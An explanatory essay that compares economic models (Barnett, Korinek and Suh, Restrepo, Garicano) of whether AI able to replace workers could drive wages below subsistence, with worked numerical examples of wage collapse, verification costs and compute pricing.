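Even if people keep control of AI and their governments, and comparative advantage leaves everyone with some work, that work might not pay a *subsistence wage*, the lowest wage that covers food, shelter and other necessities.

Tabarrok's first essay on the subject, *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless*, leaves this possibility open. He points out that workers have received 50–60% of national income for at least 200 years, although machines have taken over almost all the work people did in 1800. He also argues that less skilled workers have already faced something like AGI. Growing populations, cities and global communications put them in competition with millions of people who were better at every task, yet their incomes rose. He first credited comparative advantage, but in his later essay about horses he concluded that the main causes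 were new technology and investment, which had grown faster than the number of workers.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, uses a standard formula for an economy's output, *Y* = *AL*<sup>*a*</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>, to explain how AI could lower wages. *L* is labor, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output, which is *aAL*<sup>*a*−1</sup>*K*<sup>*b*</sup>. Because *a* is less than 1, extra labor lowers the wage unless capital or technology grows too, and they might not grow fast enough to offset the labor AI adds.

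AI that can fully replace workers has the same effect as an enormous increase in *L*. If *a* is 0.6 and *b* is 0.4, a hundredfold increase in labor with no new capital cuts the wage by 84%. If capital also grows a hundredfold, the wage returns to its original level. Barnett thinks capital could grow more slowly than AI labor, because the world's compute doubles every few years and nobody could double the American railroad network that fast.

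Barnett accepts that AI might speed up innovation enough to raise wages for many years. But innovation must eventually slow down, and then shortages of land and energy would pull wages down. In an economy without AI, wages can't stay below subsistence, because workers starve and the resulting labor shortage pushes wages back up. If AI can replace those workers, there is no shortage, and wages can fall to the cost of running the AI. Barnett guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. He doesn't predict starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare or charity.

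Mowshowitz replied to Tabarrok in *AI #99* (January 2025). He liked Tabarrok's argument and called it valid within its bounds, but saw no reason to expect the value of human labor to be "all that much higher than $0". He quoted the AI researcher known as Davidad, who estimated that within 10 to 20 years, an AI able to do an extra person's nonphysical work might cost £0.08 an hour for chips and £0.02 for solar power, plus the rent on a fifth of a square meter of desert. At that price, a person competing with it would earn about £1 for a ten-hour day. Mowshowitz suggested that a society that rich might reserve jobs for people at wages above their market value.

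### When hiring someone costs more than the work is worth

Mowshowitz also pointed out that some people can't get a job today even if they offer to work for nothing. An employer has to explain the job, check the work and fix the mistakes, and this can cost more than the work is worth. Smith leaves these costs out of his examples.

The doctor in Smith's example could earn at most $2.20 an appointment when the compute for an AI appointment cost $11. If the clinic had an AI check her diagnoses, and each check took a quarter as much compute as an AI appointment, the check would cost $2.75. She would then have to pay the clinic 55 cents per patient to keep her job. More expensive compute wouldn't help her, because the checks would also become more expensive. At $2,000 per AI appointment, she would produce $200 worth of medicine and need $500 worth of checking.

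This matters less for work that needs little checking, such as haircuts. At present, it is usually people who check AI. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the cost of human verification as the true bottleneck to growth, which would make checking a valuable human job. But under Smith's premise, AI would be at least as good at checking as people, so people would keep that job only if others insisted on human checks or human checks were cheaper.

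### The race between automation and investment

Smith and Mowshowitz both discussed a formal model from Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much compute a machine needs to do them. As technology improves, machines can do increasingly complex tasks, while only people can do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so doing more of one can't easily make up for a shortage of another.

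Automation raises wages at first, because the economy produces more and people are still scarce. Later it crowds workers into so few tasks that their pay falls. In one example with ten units of capital for every unit of labor, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks. When machines can do about 83% of tasks, wages begin a steep drop that cuts them by some 85%. By the time machines can do 91% of tasks, a worker earns no more than the machinery that could replace her. Investment pushes wages back up, because extra capital makes labor scarce again. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation.

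Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. At the start of each, machines can do 61% of tasks and workers receive 66% of income.

| Scenario | What machines learn to do | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year, but never all of them | They keep rising, while output grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
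| Aggressive AGI | Every task within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks within a few years, but never all of them | They collapse, then start growing again around year 9 |

The paper's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.40 in the model's units. In the two AGI scenarios, the wage collapses to 0.5, a 64% drop, and stays there while the economy grows by 18% a year. The same drop would cut a $60,000 salary to about $21,000.

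Wages can collapse even if there are always some tasks that only people can do. With the same parameters, wages in this case keep growing as long as machines take over less than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, and they grow fastest at 9%. Above 18%, investment can't keep up and the wage falls to 0.5.

Smith took the model to show that wages might suddenly and partly collapse but people would never become obsolete. That is accurate, since everyone in the model still works and 0.5 is well above zero. But the collapse begins before machines can do everything, and in the AGI scenarios wages never recover. A lasting shortage of compute does not protect anyone either. Korinek and Suh expect that compute may earn very high returns at first, but may earn no more than any other capital after a possibly long adjustment period.

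Mowshowitz objected that the paper assumes an otherwise normal economy in which AGI only automates existing tasks one by one, and that its conclusions are obvious once one sees this. He is right about the main model, which has working markets, a fixed set of tasks and a typical household that owns the capital. But it isn't obvious that wages could collapse while people still had tasks of their own, or that they could recover later. One extension also departs from a normal economy by letting machines automate research, after which output can become infinite in finite time. Mowshowitz thought wages would probably fall below subsistence. The main model doesn't support that, since most people could survive on $21,000 a year at today's American prices.

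The main model even gives some support to Smith's claim about abundance. Investors can build as much capital as they like, yet the rent on a unit rises from about 0.16 to 0.5. Once machines can do every task, each extra machine is as productive as the last, so building more never lowers the rent.

That changes if production also needs something nobody can make more of, such as minerals. Each extra machine then adds less than the one before, and investors stop building when the rent has fallen to 0.14, which just covers wear and tear and the return they require. The wage falls to 0.14 as well. If by then one unit of capital could do the work of ten people, the wage would be 0.014. This is close to what Mowshowitz expects, with machines so cheap that people can't live on a wage equal to the cost of replacing them with a machine. In Korinek and Suh's simulation, a fixed resource that receives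 just 10% of income makes wages peak after about ten years, even in the business-as-usual scenario.

### What it would take to replace a worker

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo reaches a result that looks much better for workers. He models an economy in which compute keeps growing and can do every kind of valuable work. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading the paper as a formal version of the argument that AI will leave some work to people because it is more valuable when used for other work.

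Restrepo distinguishes two kinds of work. *Bottleneck* work is essential to growth: the economy can grow without limit only if the amount of this work, or the value of an extra hour of it, also grows without limit. His examples include reducing existential risks. He doubts that art and sports qualify, even though people value watching other people do them. The economy can outgrow *accessory* work, which he calls "supplementary" in the paper.

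Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes on all the bottleneck work. This is a problem for Smith's example, in which AI does the engineering and leaves medicine to people. In Restrepo's version, AI starts out making only bread and people make only wine, so the supply of bread grows with compute while the supply of wine stands still. Eventually wine becomes so valuable that AI makes it too. Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out, because Ricardo's theory allows the more advanced country to produce every good.

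People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI. Their wage equals the amount of compute needed to replace them multiplied by what a unit of compute can produce elsewhere. Smith's doctor does a fifth as much as the AI, so her wage is a fifth of the price of an AI appointment. That is also the most she can earn when five of her appointments replace one by AI.

In Restrepo's model, by contrast, abundance doesn't make compute less valuable. Bottleneck work never runs out, so an extra unit of compute always produces as much as the last. If AI became six times as efficient at everything, replacing the doctor would take a sixth as much compute, but each unit of compute would be worth six times as much, so her wage wouldn't change. That is essentially Smith's argument about abundance. But if AI improved only at medicine, the value of compute would rise much less and her wage would fall.

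Workers' share of total income still shrinks toward zero. If it took one unit of compute to replace everyone and the economy had 99 units, workers would receive 1% of income. According to Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), every canonical model of automation and growth implies this decline if automation goes far enough. Wages don't have to fall, because total income can grow faster than the workers' share shrinks.

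Restrepo proves that the average wage after AGI would be at least as high as before. Suppose a representative group of workers moved to a place without AI. Each would produce output worth the old average wage there, while the economy they left would lose output worth the new average wage for each worker. If the old wage were higher, the move would increase total output. But a competitive market already produces as much as possible, so the old wage can't be higher.

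The proof assumes that workers who leave need only their skills. As Restrepo presents the model, output depends only on human work and compute. Real workers would also need land, buildings and tools, which AI could have used for something else. Korinek and Suh's model shows how much this could matter. Workers in their model earn a wage of 0.5 after AGI, exactly what they would earn if machines couldn't do anything, and are 64% worse off than at the start of the simulation.

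The guarantee also covers only average pay. People whose skills take a lot of compute to copy could earn far more than before, and others far less. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) argues that movement and handling objects may need much more compute than mathematics or logic, in which case Smith's bricklayer would do better than his doctor. If the essential physical tasks took enough compute, and total compute were limited, workers could keep a lasting share of income.

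Many current jobs may survive because they are accessory work. In Fortune's (2026) summary of Restrepo's explanation, most work isn't "important enough to bother replacing". But people keep a job only while they cost less than the compute that would replace them, and Restrepo finds that employment in accessory work is stable but wages don't grow.

Both writers can find some support in the model. Smith's case benefits from its assumptions that compute never runs out of equally productive uses, that people and AI don't compete for land, and that people need no supervision. Mowshowitz can point to its result that AI does all the essential work itself, so wages depend on how much compute it takes to replace someone. A shortage of compute does help workers during the transition. According to Restrepo, AI would go first to its most valuable uses, such as science, and wages elsewhere would decline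 gradually. If compute were already plentiful when the technology arrived, wages would drop suddenly.

### Could compute run out of useful work?

The economists Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model what happens if AI can do every job. Garicano (2025) explains and extends their work in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*. In the model, workers and AI solve problems, and some can solve more than others.

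As long as there are more problems than compute can handle, compute has a price and everyone has a job. Employers pay people to solve problems because doing so saves compute. If there is more compute than the problems require and AI can work without human help, some compute sits idle and its price falls to zero. Everyone who knows less than the AI then loses their job, which could mean everyone if AGI is as Smith imagines it.

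The result is very different if every problem still needs a person to make a judgment, take responsibility or do something physical. Human time is then the scarce resource, and all the income goes to workers. Garicano gives the example of radiologists, who are in greater demand and better paid than ever, even though some AI systems were beating them on benchmarks by 2017.

Garicano also considers that businesses might create more problems for AI to solve. To do this, they have to turn a vague need into a clear task, supply the data and check the result. Suppose a solved problem is worth $100 and AI solves 90% of the problems it attempts, so an attempt is worth $90 on average. If preparing the task costs $30, businesses can pay up to $60 for the compute, and they will keep creating tasks until compute is scarce. If preparing it costs $95, they won't create the task, so any spare compute has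 no use and its price is zero.

This is the best reply to the idea that builders will add compute until it is nearly worthless. But it works only if the cost of preparing another task stays low, however many tasks AI has already done. Once people have met their most pressing needs, the next task may be worth less or cost more to prepare, which would lower the price of compute. Even a lasting price of $60 wouldn't guarantee a living wage, because AI might need very little compute to do what a person does in a day.

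### Why today's jobs can't settle it

Smith and Mowshowitz both expect people to do well while AI cannot yet do everything. When Mowshowitz answered Smith in 2024, he thought AI was still raising wages and making everyone richer.

The evidence from 2025 fits both views. As Garicano notes, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in payroll data that early-career employment was falling in the jobs more exposed to AI, while Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that AI helped less experienced and lower-skilled customer support agents the most. Falling employment hurts young workers, but replacing some beginners doesn't mean AI can do every job yet.

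Good figures wouldn't settle the matter either, because in Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI scenario wages rise for a while, as they do under business as usual, before they collapse.
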